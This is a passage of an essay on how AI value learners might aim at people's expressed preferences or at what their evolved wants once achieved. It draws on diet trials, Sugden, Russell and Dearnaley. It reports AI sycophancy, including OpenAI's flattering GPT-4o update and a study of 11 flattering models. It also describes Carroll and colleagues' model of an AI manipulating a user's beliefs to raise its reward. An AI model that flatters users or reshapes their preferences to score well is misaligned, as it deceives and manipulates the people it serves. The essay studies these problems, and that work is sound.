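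The extra calories on the ultra-processed diet came from fat and from carbohydrates other than sugar. The volunteers ate about the same amount of sugar on both diets, 93 grams a day on the ultra-processed one and 97 on the other, so a sweet tooth doesn't seem to explain the difference. They also didn't report liking the ultra-processed meals more. Their ratings of pleasantness differed by about five points on a 100-point scale, which could easily have been chance. They did eat the ultra-processed meals faster, and apart from drinks, those meals had about 85% more calories per gram. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) suggests that fullness signals from the gut may have reached the brain too late.

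A Dutch trial supports this explanation. Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025), in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, gave 41 adults two ultra-processed diets, one of foods whose texture makes people eat slowly and the other of foods that people eat quickly. People ate 369 fewer calories a day on the slow diet, and differences in how much they liked the meals did not account for this. Their weight didn't differ between the diets after two weeks, though they lost a little fat on the slow one.

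If speed matters this much, part of the mismatch may lie in what makes people stop eating rather than in what they want to eat. A system that learns from behaviour, like the method described earlier, would infer from the volunteers' extra 508 calories that they valued the ultra-processed food more. Their own ratings give little support for that inference, since they did not rate the food as noticeably more enjoyable.

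Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues (2025), in *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, reanalysed the data from the hospital ward. Not counting drinks and snacks, people ate 57% more food by weight on the unprocessed diet than on the ultra-processed one, yet took in about 330 fewer calories a day. They ate large helpings of spinach, broccoli and green beans and left steak, pasta and cream on their plates. The usual explanation, that people crave calories, doesn't predict this. Brunstrom and colleagues suggest that people also seek vitamins and minerals. On the unprocessed diet, these came largely from fruit and vegetables, which fill the stomach. On the ultra-processed diet, they came from foods that were also rich in calories. For example, the best source of vitamin A was French toast sticks and pancakes rather than carrots and spinach.

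The researchers designed the original trial for a different purpose, and the reanalysis can't show what guided people's choices. But if Brunstrom and colleagues are right, "getting calories" is too narrow a description of what human appetites evolved to do, and a system that aimed at the evolved function of eating would need a better description.

In the longest of the trials, *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight*, Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025) delivered food to 55 overweight adults in England, who spent eight weeks on a minimally processed diet and eight on an ultra-processed one. Both diets followed official healthy-eating advice. People lost 2.06% of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed diet. On the minimally processed diet, their cravings for savoury food also eased more, and they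 found it easier to resist the food they craved most. Their cravings for sweet food eased more too, but that difference could have been due to chance.

The same people rated the minimally processed food lower for flavour. Louie (2026), in *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, reports that 18% of participants dropped out while on the minimally processed diet and none while on the ultra-processed diet. An AI that judged by flavour ratings and dropouts would have chosen the ultra-processed diet for them, while one that judged by how well they could resist cravings would have chosen the minimally processed diet. What they wanted also changed with what they ate over eight weeks, so an AI would have drawn different conclusions about the same person depending on when it observed them.

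Louie's main criticism is that the trials comparing ultra-processed with minimally processed diets can't isolate the effect of processing, because the diets also differed in other ways. In a Japanese trial, nine men ate about 814 more calories a day on ultra-processed food, but that diet had much less fibre. In a Copenhagen trial with 43 men, the ultra-processed diet had 20 times as much added sugar for the same calories and about a quarter of the fibre. *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake* notes that the men in Copenhagen didn't gain a significant amount of weight on the ultra-processed diet. Their weight differed between the two diets because they lost weight on the unprocessed one.

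These objections matter a great deal for food policy but less for the question of mismatch, since refined flour, soft textures and added sugar are all recent, whichever of them causes overeating. The trials give good evidence that a changed food supply can make people eat more over a few weeks without liking the food more. They don't test the evolutionary explanation, and their results are compatible with human appetite having no particular evolutionary history.

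### Comparisons between ways of life

Researchers study people whose lives are closer to older conditions to learn what human traits did in those conditions. Lloyd and colleagues report that nearly everyone on a modern Western diet has some fatty deposits in their blood vessels, and that the Westerners with the fewest have about as many as the worst-affected people in the Trobriand Islands of Melanesia. Kaplan, Thompson and colleagues scanned the hearts of 705 adults who live by foraging and small-scale farming in the Bolivian Amazon (*Coronary atherosclerosis in indigenous South American Tsimane*, 2017). They found no calcium deposits in the coronary arteries of 85% of them, which is remarkably healthy for their age.

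These differences are large, but the groups differ in diet, exercise, infections and much else, so the comparisons can't identify which factor is responsible. Small-scale societies today also differ from those of the Stone Age. Goetz, Pillsworth and colleagues (2019), in *Evolutionary Mismatch in Mating*, point out that shotguns, chainsaws, vaccines, birth control and paid work have changed life there too. The comparisons also measure clogged arteries rather than preferences. They show that an industrial way of life is bad for the heart, but not how much of the damage comes from people getting what they want and how much from things they never chose.

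Near the end of the Second World War, the German occupiers cut off food to part of the Netherlands for seven months. Decades later, Dutch people who had been in the womb during the famine had more diet-related disease than those born earlier or later. One explanation is that hunger disrupted their development. Another is that their bodies developed to suit a lifetime of scarcity, which a mother's hunger usually signaled in the past, but the famine ended. Lloyd and colleagues consider the second explanation a good example of a mismatch hypothesis that suggests new research. The case also shows that a person's body can be poorly suited to conditions that changed within their own lifetime.

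Most of the evidence on loneliness, status and romance is correlational. Goetz and colleagues estimate that an ancestral human met perhaps a few dozen possible partners in a lifetime, while a dating app can show hundreds in a few days. They review studies that link heavy social media use with anxiety, depression and low self-esteem. We can't tell from this link alone whether social media makes people unhappy or unhappy people use it more.

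O, Aspden and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the gap*, tried to measure mismatch across a person's whole lifestyle. Their questionnaire, the evolutionary mismatched lifestyle scale, has 36 items in seven areas, including diet, exercise, relationships and social media. In developing it with 1,901 participants, they found that scores were associated with physical and mental health. But they measured lifestyle and health at the same time, so the association could partly reflect poor health keeping people from exercising or seeing friends. They also chose areas of life that earlier research had already linked to health, so an association would be expected even without a theory of evolutionary mismatch.

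The pilot study raises a further doubt. Fifteen people rated 89 draft items, and on average they rated 88 of them less than adequate at capturing how natural or unnatural a person's surroundings are. O and colleagues concluded that the idea was probably too abstract for people without training, and from then on they judged the items by clarity alone. They may have been right about the raters, but the claim that the scale measures mismatch rather than unhealthy living now rests on the judgment of the experts who helped write it.

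AI companions are a newer candidate for mismatch, since they supply attention and sympathy without a person who could help in an emergency. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 adults to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. Participants who used it more were lonelier, depended on it more and spent less time with others. But participants chose how much to use it, so the link between heavy use and loneliness is a correlation. Lonely people may have had more reason to talk to it.

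### Small families and distant descendants

Yong and colleagues attribute very low birth rates, among other problems, to mismatch, and small families look like the clearest case of human wants failing to serve fitness. But parents with two children can give each of them more education and money than parents with four, which could in principle lead to more grandchildren and great-grandchildren. If so, the wish for a small family might still serve its ancestral function.

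This hypothesis is demanding because a couple with two children will have as many grandchildren as a couple with four only if each of their children has twice as many children. Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested it with records of about 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and of their descendants. Having fewer children was associated with greater social and economic success for descendants across four generations, especially in families that were already well off. It was not associated with greater reproductive success, and people with fewer children ended up with fewer descendants.

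This is an observational study of one rich country over less than a century, and a crisis that killed mainly the poor might have produced a different result. Still, the study counts descendants, so it gives direct evidence of effects on fitness that most mismatch researchers have to infer. In this population, people lowered their own fitness through the choices that helped their children and grandchildren prosper. Few people would say these families chose badly. An AI that helped their great-grandchildren have as many descendants as possible would be promoting an outcome that the family had given up, knowingly or not, for things it cared about more.

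### Objections to the mismatch hypothesis

Critics doubt that anyone knows enough about the past to identify the conditions human preferences evolved to fit. The philosopher David Buller argues in *Adapting Minds* (2005) that accounts of the problems our ancestors faced are either too general to explain much or largely speculation. Ancestors had to choose mates, for example, but what made a choice good depended on details of their social lives that left few traces. Ancestral conditions also varied. CASTAC's *Modern Lives and Stone Age Minds* describes how popular writers contrast the present with the Pleistocene, a period of about two million years in which people lived in many climates and ate many diets.

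Lloyd and colleagues accept that ancestral conditions varied and reply that researchers should work out the relevant environment separately for each trait. Some genes that affect human appetite are so old that roundworms have them too, while parts of our digestion may reflect the last few thousand years of farming. A trait can also evolve to handle variation. For example, people whose ancestors lived with strong seasons can tan because the sunlight varied over the year. This reply works well for appetite, where researchers can compare species and study how the body works. It helps less with mate choice or social status, where Buller thinks we lack the important facts.

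Another objection is that humans have kept evolving. Adults in parts of Europe and Africa evolved the ability to digest milk, through different mutations, after their ancestors took up dairying. The biologists Kevin Laland and Gillian Brown also argue that people build environments that suit them, with clothes, houses and farms, so we should expect less mismatch than talk of Stone Age minds implies. The growth of the human population since the Pleistocene supports their argument, because it shows that modern surroundings, whatever their faults, have kept far more people alive than the savannah did.

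Lloyd and colleagues reply that cultural change also takes time and that culture isn't always adaptive. Building our own environment may also sometimes make mismatch worse, because people build to satisfy their wants, which are only proxies for what is good for survival. Sweet shops, for example, can harm people's teeth because they satisfy the taste for sugar so well. Laland and Brown's argument is strongest where a want still tracks what is good for survival, as the desire for warmth does, and weakest where manufacturers can cheaply supply the cue without the thing it used to indicate.

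The philosopher Subrena Smith goes further and questions whether evolutionary explanations of behaviour can be tested at all. In *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2020), she argues that researchers would have to show that a mechanism in modern minds is the same as one in ancestral minds, that we inherited it from our ancestors, and that it had the same function then. Minds don't fossilize, and people might behave as their ancestors did through learning rather than a dedicated mechanism. Cofnas reports a related worry that the labels "new" and "old" are easy to switch. One can call vegetarianism new because our ancestors ate meat, or old because every society has food taboos.

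Lloyd and colleagues respond to the charge of telling "just-so stories" by saying that such stories are only hypotheses nobody has tested yet. That is a fair reply for claims about polarized light or milk, which researchers went on to test. But it doesn't answer Smith's objection that, for many psychological claims, no available test would separate an inherited mechanism from a learned habit. Mismatch hypotheses therefore deserve very different amounts of trust. The hypothesis about insects and solar panels is very well established. The one about human appetite is well supported in outline, though its details keep changing. Claims about status, romance and loneliness are mostly plausible suggestions.

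### From a lost function to a reason to change

Even proof that a want no longer produces an effect it once did would not show that people should give it up. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that they wanted the thing for the sake of the lost effect, or that it now hurts them or someone else. The man who buys biscuits every week gets plenty of calories from them, so his liking for them may still serve its function, if that function is defined narrowly as getting calories. His reason to change is that he wants to eat less sugar, and he would have that reason even if the taste for sweetness had no evolutionary history.

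Evolutionary mismatch may also explain some generosity toward strangers. In experiments where two strangers play an anonymous game once, each does better by keeping money back whatever the other does, yet Cofnas notes that about half of the players cooperate. The psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa argues that our ancestors had no anonymous dealings, so our minds treat every partner as someone we may meet again. The choices alone don't establish this, since people who simply care about fairness would make them too. But even if Kanazawa is right, his explanation doesn't show that a player is wrong if she says she knew she would never meet the stranger and wanted to be decent anyway.

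Mismatch is a relation between a want and its surroundings, so changing either one can end it. Lloyd and colleagues list several ways to do this, drawn from Terry Burnham and Jay Phelan. People can add a better option, such as a sweetener in place of sugar, or remove a bad one, such as by going to a casino without a credit card. They can change what they want, by taking a drug that makes alcohol unpleasant or by eating before shopping. They can also rely on willpower, but it often fails.

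An AI that orders the man's groceries would face the same choice. It could leave biscuits off the list, find a kind that takes longer to eat, or try to talk him out of liking them. Research on mismatch can help it predict which of these would reduce the sugar he eats. Feeding trials can't establish whether the AI should be allowed to try to change his tastes, or whether he would rather keep the biscuits and accept the consequences.

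## The case for learning what people choose and say they want

People who want value learners to aim at expressed preferences think that if nobody else has the standing to say whether the man should keep his biscuits, the obvious course is to let him decide.

### Who may correct a preference

The economist Robert Sugden defends people's choices even though he doesn't think people are rational. His book *The Community of Advantage* (2018) starts from evidence that choices shift with the setting. For example, cafeteria customers pick different food when the manager rearranges the counter. Many behavioural economists respond that policy should serve the preferences these customers would have with full information, attention and self-control. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden objects that this assumes an "inner rational agent" in each person, whose consistent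 preferences would emerge if the person stopped making errors. The economists have never explained how this agent reasons. People who made no errors might still choose cake more often when it was at the front of the counter, in which case there would be no true preference for a policy to restore.

Sugden's own standard is the *opportunity criterion*, which holds that having more options is in a person's interest, whether or not her choices among them are consistent. He compares this to preferring a larger pension, which a 30-year-old can do without knowing whether she will spend it on a world cruise, dementia care or stray dogs. The criterion rests on the claim that each person is the ultimate authority on his or her own interests. Godden, in *“The Community of Advantage” by Robert Sugden*, expects many readers to object to the moral relativism in this claim. Sugden replies that he is advising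 people about their interests, as a financial adviser would, and not ruling on what matters morally.

Anyone who wants to override a choice also has to identify correctly what is wrong with it. Sugden discusses an experiment in which people valued the same investment twice, once described by its final payout and once by its rate of return. When someone who misunderstood compound interest gave two different values, the researchers treated the one based on the payout as correct. Sugden answers that the two descriptions are like two languages, and neither is truer than the other. This seems too generous to a confused investor, who may not know how much money she will get. But his example shows that whoever corrects her has to make a judgment of their own, even when the error looks like one of arithmetic.

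Those who correct a person's apparent preferences can also have interests of their own. A supermarket that ran the man's grocery assistant might decide that he really wants the products that earn it the most profit, and he would have trouble proving otherwise. But his purchases and instructions are on record, so he can point to them, and an auditor can check how well the assistant predicted them.

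Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, imagines Jane, an overweight woman who knows what dieticians advise and usually picks cream cake over fruit. He drafts eight reasons she might give for her choice. In one, she resolves not to have cake and then can't resist it. In the others she defends choosing it, for example because her fat grandparents lived long lives or because the experts will soon change their minds. Sugden guesses that few people in Jane's position would blame a lack of self-control, but he has no survey to support this. Sunstein (2024), who co-wrote the book Sugden was criticising, replies that there is a great deal of evidence from many countries that people do want nudges toward health. Both could be right, since Jane might welcome a healthier cafeteria and still deny that choosing cake was a mistake.

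The opportunity criterion applies only partly to AI. The designer of a shop or a website can follow it by keeping options open, but the man's assistant has to put particular things in the basket. Dold, van Emmerick and Fabian (2025) call the criterion a step in the right direction but insufficient, because people also need the capabilities that let them feel in control of their choices.

### A machine that isn't sure what people want

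In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that it should use human behaviour as its source of evidence about them. The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to accept correction, because a machine already sure of its goal would have nothing to learn from a person who told it to stop.

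Suppose the grocery assistant is considering a bulk order of biscuits. It estimates a 70% chance that the man would welcome the order, a gain of 10 points, and a 30% chance that he would be annoyed, a loss of 10 points. Ordering without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points on average. If the assistant asks and he always answers correctly, it orders only when he wants the biscuits, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 points on average. If he gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 7 − 10e, so the assistant does better by not asking when e is above 0.3.

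Russell's machine therefore defers to people only while it estimates that their answers are fairly reliable. Evolved wants can make those answers less reliable, especially when a company can cheaply supply whatever triggers the wants.

### What people rate highly

Approval is a good candidate for such a want. Seeking approval probably helped ancestors who depended on their neighbours' goodwill, and a chatbot can supply approval without the goodwill. Studies of flattering AI have not tested this explanation, but they do show how people respond to the approval.

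OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, more sycophantic, meaning more prone to flatter users or agree with them excessively. Among other changes, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The new version, which finished rolling out on 25 April 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

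Before the launch, a small number of users had tried the update and seemed to like it, while some expert testers reported that it felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and later admitted that this was a mistake. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The company thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that the thumbs data probably made things worse. Because the update combined several changes, we can't tell from this episode how much the thumbs data contributed. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, suggests that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the request and rates the answer.

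A defender of expressed preferences can point out that users' reactions helped expose the problem as well as cause it, since OpenAI counts user feedback among the signals that led it to reverse the update.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models for the same tendency. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave them 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had ruled against the writer every time, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

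The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering version compared with the critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

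| Participants' answers | Imagined quarrel | Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I would try to repair things | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The reply was good | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| I would come back for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People thus preferred the advice that made them less willing to make up. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery. Participants rated a reply more highly, and were more willing to come back, when they thought a person had written it. But who they thought had written it made no detectable difference to how justified they felt or how willing they were to make up.

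The experiments had no neutral version, so part of the gap may come from the criticism rather than the flattery. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, and some of the people who came away feeling justified may have been right. After a single conversation, the researchers measured what people intended to do, not what they later did. Still, participants often described the flattering replies as objective or fair, so their high ratings came partly from mistaking flattery for a fair assessment.

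### What people click on

Social media companies rely on behaviour more than on ratings, and their algorithms typically rank posts by how likely a user is to reply, share or linger. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users about the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The algorithm's picks expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility between political camps (by 0.24), and they made readers feel worse about their political opponents (by 0.17).

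The researchers asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Users rated the algorithm's picks slightly higher overall than tweets in the plain chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political picks 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm keeps people on the site for longer. So for political tweets, what people do differs from what they say they want. The gap is real but modest, and it gives little support to the idea that feeds mostly show people things they would rather not see.

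Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the tweets by the users' answers. The new feed contained less anger and hostility, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. This analysis was exploratory and drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the algorithm had originally picked. With a larger pool, users might have chosen civil tweets from their opponents.

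Sugden's criterion gives no reason to object to Twitter's original algorithmic feed, because users could switch to the chronological feed, and those who didn't had declined that option.

### A learner that changes what it learns

People's preferences change, partly because of the products they use, but all of this assumes that preferences stay the same while a system measures them. Sugden concedes that his book doesn't consider tastes that spread from person to person. In his example, adapted from his critics, a new hypermarket near a small German town shapes its customers' preferences and then their neighbours', even though the neighbours haven't chosen anything.

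Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, treat the problem formally. (Russell is one of the authors.) In the standard model of planning, R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′. They add θ, the person's state of mind, so that the reward becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), and they allow the AI's actions to change θ. A designer then has to choose whose judgment to add up over time. Two of the options are

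U_now = Σₜ R_θ(t)(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

U_start = Σₜ R_θ(0)(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

Under U_now, the person judges each step in the state of mind they have reached by then, while under U_start, the person as they were at the beginning judges every step.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. The first exposure scores −100 because he hates the idea, but it turns him into a believer, and every later exposure scores +100. Three exposures therefore total +100 under U_now, so a system that maximizes U_now will convert him. A system that maximizes U_start leaves him alone, but if Bob had already been a believer when it learned his preferences, it would work to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come close to U_now. Learning someone's preferences once and then optimizing for them comes close to U_start. A therapy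 chatbot built this way could keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that its user endorsed on the first day and would otherwise have come to question.

The mathematics doesn't determine which Bob should count. The same numbers could describe a boy who hates piano practice and later loves it, and most people would then side with the later self. An AI can also reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In an experiment cited in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), short conversations with an AI reduced it by 20% on average, for at least two months. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change. Each either rewarded influence that seems objectionable or was so cautious that in many situations the AI would do best to do nothing. These results describe ideal behaviour in a model and don't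 measure how much real systems manipulate people.

Tomašev and colleagues model a whole population in which everyone has a personal assistant. A person's values V move toward E, the values that would serve them best in current conditions, at rate w. They also move toward M, the assistant's picture of the person's values, at rate α. The assistant updates M toward V at rate λ. If conditions shift steadily by v per step, and we leave other influences aside, it follows from these rules that M trails V by v/λ. The assistant therefore keeps pulling its user back toward an earlier self, and the user trails E by

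(v/w) × (1 + α/λ).

The gap is v/w without an assistant and five times as large with one when α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. People in the model also use an assistant more when M is close to V, so a person and an assistant can fall behind together while trust stays high. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. They conclude that assistants should adapt to changes in people's values, which a higher λ would achieve. But the model assumes that some set of values fits the times best, which a defender of expressed preferences has no reason to accept.

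*Constructive Alignment* goes further and proposes that designers should govern how AI changes people's preferences, so that the changes are free of manipulation and people endorse them on reflection. Anyone who accepts this proposal has given up expressed preference as the target. The paper also notes that even asking people what they prefer influences their preferences. People like a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though the odds are the same.

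### Repairs, and how much reflection they need

Defenders of learning from expressed preferences can argue that the fault lies with the thumbs-up button and that researchers should ask better questions. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 answers from 75 countries in which people described in their own words how an AI should behave. Almost half (49%) asked for truthfulness, the only value that more than a quarter requested, but they meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion and some unpopular views. Many respondents also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request, which a choice between two answers can't express. The answers averaged only 40 words, so they record what came to mind first.

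Asking people better questions already prompts some reflection. Milli and colleagues describe survey answers as the more reflective kind of preference, so a designer who trusts them over clicks is favoring what users want when they stop to think. Having someone other than the user rate an AI's answers might reduce flattery, but the ratings would then no longer express the user's own preference.

Another repair is to judge satisfaction over a longer period. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode, attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help with advice that users like at first but think foolish a week later. But Carroll and colleagues show that, under weak conditions, maximising U_now over a long enough period always gives an AI a reason to influence its user.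 A woman who is satisfied after a year may have had good advice, or the AI may have changed what satisfies her. To tell these apart, a designer would have to ask whether she would approve of the change if she knew how it came about, which is a question about her reflective preferences.

Letting users set their own filters needs the least reflection, and the users do all of it themselves. OpenAI also promised more of this control, including a choice of default personalities. But people sometimes override their own settings. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who for health reasons tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order her a burger. Both instructions are expressed preferences, so the assistant can hold her to the first only if something makes it count for more, such as her having thought about it beforehand.

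Sugden accepts some cases of this sort. The economist Richard Thaler once took a bowl of cashews away from his dinner guests, and they immediately thanked him, which is good evidence that they wanted him to do it. We have no such evidence about Alice unless she gives it. Filters also don't help people who like flattery and would switch it on, and people who never open the settings get whatever the company chose.

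### The three test cases

The position handles the sweet tooth well. Jane gets her cake, because nothing she has chosen or said is a reason to withhold it. The man with the biscuits has said he wants less sugar, so he can tell his assistant to leave them off the list and to wait a day before letting him change that rule. The delay favours what he wants after sleeping on it over what he wants in the moment, but he asked for the delay himself.

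The position has even less difficulty explaining the parents' love for their child, because they say they want to help their daughter and act accordingly. But helping her can leave other children with fewer opportunities. Sugden argues that markets can't be fair, because people can all have a wide range of opportunities only if each person's range may shrink when others use theirs. School places work in much the same way. If every assistant serves its own family's wishes, the places will tend to go to children whose parents have the best assistants.

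The landlord who turns away foreign applicants is a much harder case for this position, because his authority over his own life doesn't extend to whether other people have a home. Asking him what he wants, instead of copying his past decisions, might help a little. Milli and colleagues report that in a study of Facebook, ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced the bias toward their own race or religion that ranking by engagement had produced. But in Milli and colleagues' own study, users still chose attacks on their political opponents when asked, and a landlord who thinks his suspicion is prudent will say so.

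A defender could reply that the applicants have preferences too, and that they expressed them by applying. The assistant would then have to weigh their wish for the flat against the landlord's wish to refuse them, and it can't learn how from anything either side has said or done. Adding up everyone's preferences might not help the applicants, because the total could still go against them if enough of the neighbours shared the landlord's suspicion.

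## The case for learning what preferences evolved to achieve

An AI could use selected functions to correct people's preferences without asking them or an expert what they should want. An assistant built to serve these functions would check whether Jane's liking for cream cake still does for her what it did for her ancestors. This standard is also hard to manipulate, because no AI can change what helped a person's ancestors survive. By contrast, the AI in Carroll and colleagues' example could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and then satisfy his new preferences.

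### Three targets that evolution suggests

An AI could maximize people's genetic fitness and treat every want as a means to more descendants. It could separately serve the function each want evolved to perform, such as securing nourishment for hunger and safety for fear. Or it could serve the wants people would have if natural selection had adapted them to present conditions.

Samuelson and Swinkels's model, in which a taste y makes up for an agent's poor information, shows how far these targets differ. In the old world, the best taste for eating was y = 1/3. Once skipping a meal gave a 0.8 chance of success, it became y = −0.6, a distaste. Suppose an AI that knows all the odds now chooses whether an agent that still has the old taste eats one extra meal. Refusing the meal doesn't mean starving. The figures in the table follow from the model's assumptions but do not appear in the paper.

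| What the AI serves | If eating gives a 0.5 chance of success | If eating gives a 0.9 chance | Share of all meals accepted | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Never eats | Always eats | 20% | 0.820 |
| The taste's function, taken as getting food as often as before | Eats 83% of the time | Always eats | 78% | 0.628 |
| The re-adapted taste, choosing as an agent with that taste would | Never eats | Eats 30% of the time | 8% | 0.805 |
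| The re-adapted taste, using the AI's full knowledge | Never eats | Never eats | 0% | 0.800 |

If we define a taste's function broadly, as keeping the eater alive to reproduce, an AI that serves that function makes the same choices as one that maximizes fitness.

The re-adapted taste leads to different choices depending on who applies it. A distaste of −0.6 suits an agent that underrates how safe it is to skip a meal. The AI doesn't make that mistake, so the same distaste makes it skip meals too often. The inherited taste has the same defect, even in the world that produced it. An agent there with y = 1/3 and poor information succeeds 52.5% of the time. If a fully informed AI served that agent's taste, it would accept every meal, and the agent would succeed only 50% of the time.

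A designer who prefers to target the wants people would have if they were re-adapted also has to choose the environment they would be adapted to, and the present one includes AI advisers. An agent that correctly judges how its actions affect its chances of leaving descendants doesn't need a taste for eating, because it would eat in order to have descendants. People perfectly adapted to excellent advice would therefore want only descendants, and this target would be the same as fitness.

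### Dearnaley's definition of human values

In *Grounding value learning in evolutionary psychology*, Dearnaley defines human values as the adaptations that humans, as a social species, have concerning which outcomes they prefer. He wants AI to aim at these preferences rather than at maximizing fitness. Evolutionary theory explains what the preferences are and when they go wrong. For example, people like flowers, presumably because flowers grew in good places to gather food. Dearnaley thinks the liking is reason enough for an AI town planner to plant them, whether or not anyone still gathers food there.

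Some of these adaptations serve a person's own family, such as the wish to have all the money in every bank in town. Others are compromises that let people live together, such as the sense that most of that money belongs to other people. Dearnaley takes the evolved sense of fairness to mean that an AI should count all members of a society equally, and includes everyone in the world in that society because trade now connects them.

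He doesn't expect evolved intuitions to rank every outcome. They clearly forbid killing everyone, but they leave open much of the balance between individual freedom and social cohesion, which different societies can settle in their own ways. He also admits that evolutionary psychology is immature and that much of it is plausible guesswork. AI systems would have to nearly complete the field before they could learn human values from it. He claims that the definition gives them a clear question to research, whereas nobody knows whether Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition would converge on a single answer.

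The proposal is weakest on maladaptive wants. Dearnaley considers what AIs should do about people's love of sugar and fat. They could respect it and let people eat themselves to death, serve the wants people would have if they were perfectly evolved for today's environment, find a compromise, or develop better versions of the appetite drug Ozempic. He concedes that evolutionary psychology doesn't really settle this, because it predicts best when a species has had time to adapt to its environment.

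He looks instead at how societies mostly leave people alone when little is at stake, and turn to warning labels and nagging when the danger is greater. He says most people want this, because they like sugar but don't want to die. So for wants that are seriously maladaptive and have no easy fix, he falls back on what people would say if they knew more, thought faster and were "more evolved". When a reader remarked that this made the proposal continuous with extrapolated volition, he largely agreed. His AI could thus use evolutionary theory to look for errors in people's wants, but would decide what to do about them based on what people would want on reflection.

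### The body's interests

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks AI alignment attends too much to the brain's preferences and neglects the rest of the body. The body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and much else within healthy limits, mostly without our awareness. Miller thinks it has goals at least in the sense that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a house within a range of temperatures. Organs can't report their goals, so an AI would have to learn them from evolutionary biology and medicine. This would also help it care for infants and coma patients, who can't express preferences.

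In one of his examples, a martial artist tells her sparring robot to come at her as hard as it can, but she doesn't know how to tell it how much pressure her elbow can take. In another, a teenager with anorexia says she is overweight and shouldn't eat, while her body signals that she may soon die.

The martial artist already wants to avoid a broken elbow, and the robot needs anatomy to serve that preference, so her case doesn't require us to attribute values to her body. The teenager is a better example for Miller, because what she says she wants could kill her. But he also describes people whose minds should perhaps prevail over their bodies, such as a dying patient who wants an end to severe pain, or a firefighter who risks death to save others. Their bodies are working to survive too. To help the teenager eat and also respect the patient's wishes, a designer needs some standard besides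 the body's evolved goals.

Miller also briefly considers the fitness target. He suggests that AI should perhaps serve the genes in the testes and ovaries, which can outlast any brain, but he leaves the argument for another essay.

### Goodness without genes

The philosopher Philippa Foot also judged living things by their functions. Her book *Natural Goodness* (2001), as quoted in *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*, ties this natural goodness to how an individual relates to the "life form" of its species. She did not use "function" to mean what helped an organism's ancestors spread genes.

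Millum (2006), in *Natural Goodness and Natural Evil*, explains how such judgments work. Worker bees have stings, so a worker bee without one is defective, but a wolf without one isn't. The feature must also play a part in the creature's life, so a good heart has to pump blood but doesn't have to make the usual sound. Foot thinks moral judgments have the same structure. People need virtues to live well as humans, so a cruel or unjust person has a defect of the will.

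Foot distinguishes functions in this sense from adaptations. Calling something an adaptation is a claim about a species' history, while its function is the part it plays in the life that members of the species lead at a given time. An AI that followed Foot would try to help people live good human lives, however many descendants they had.

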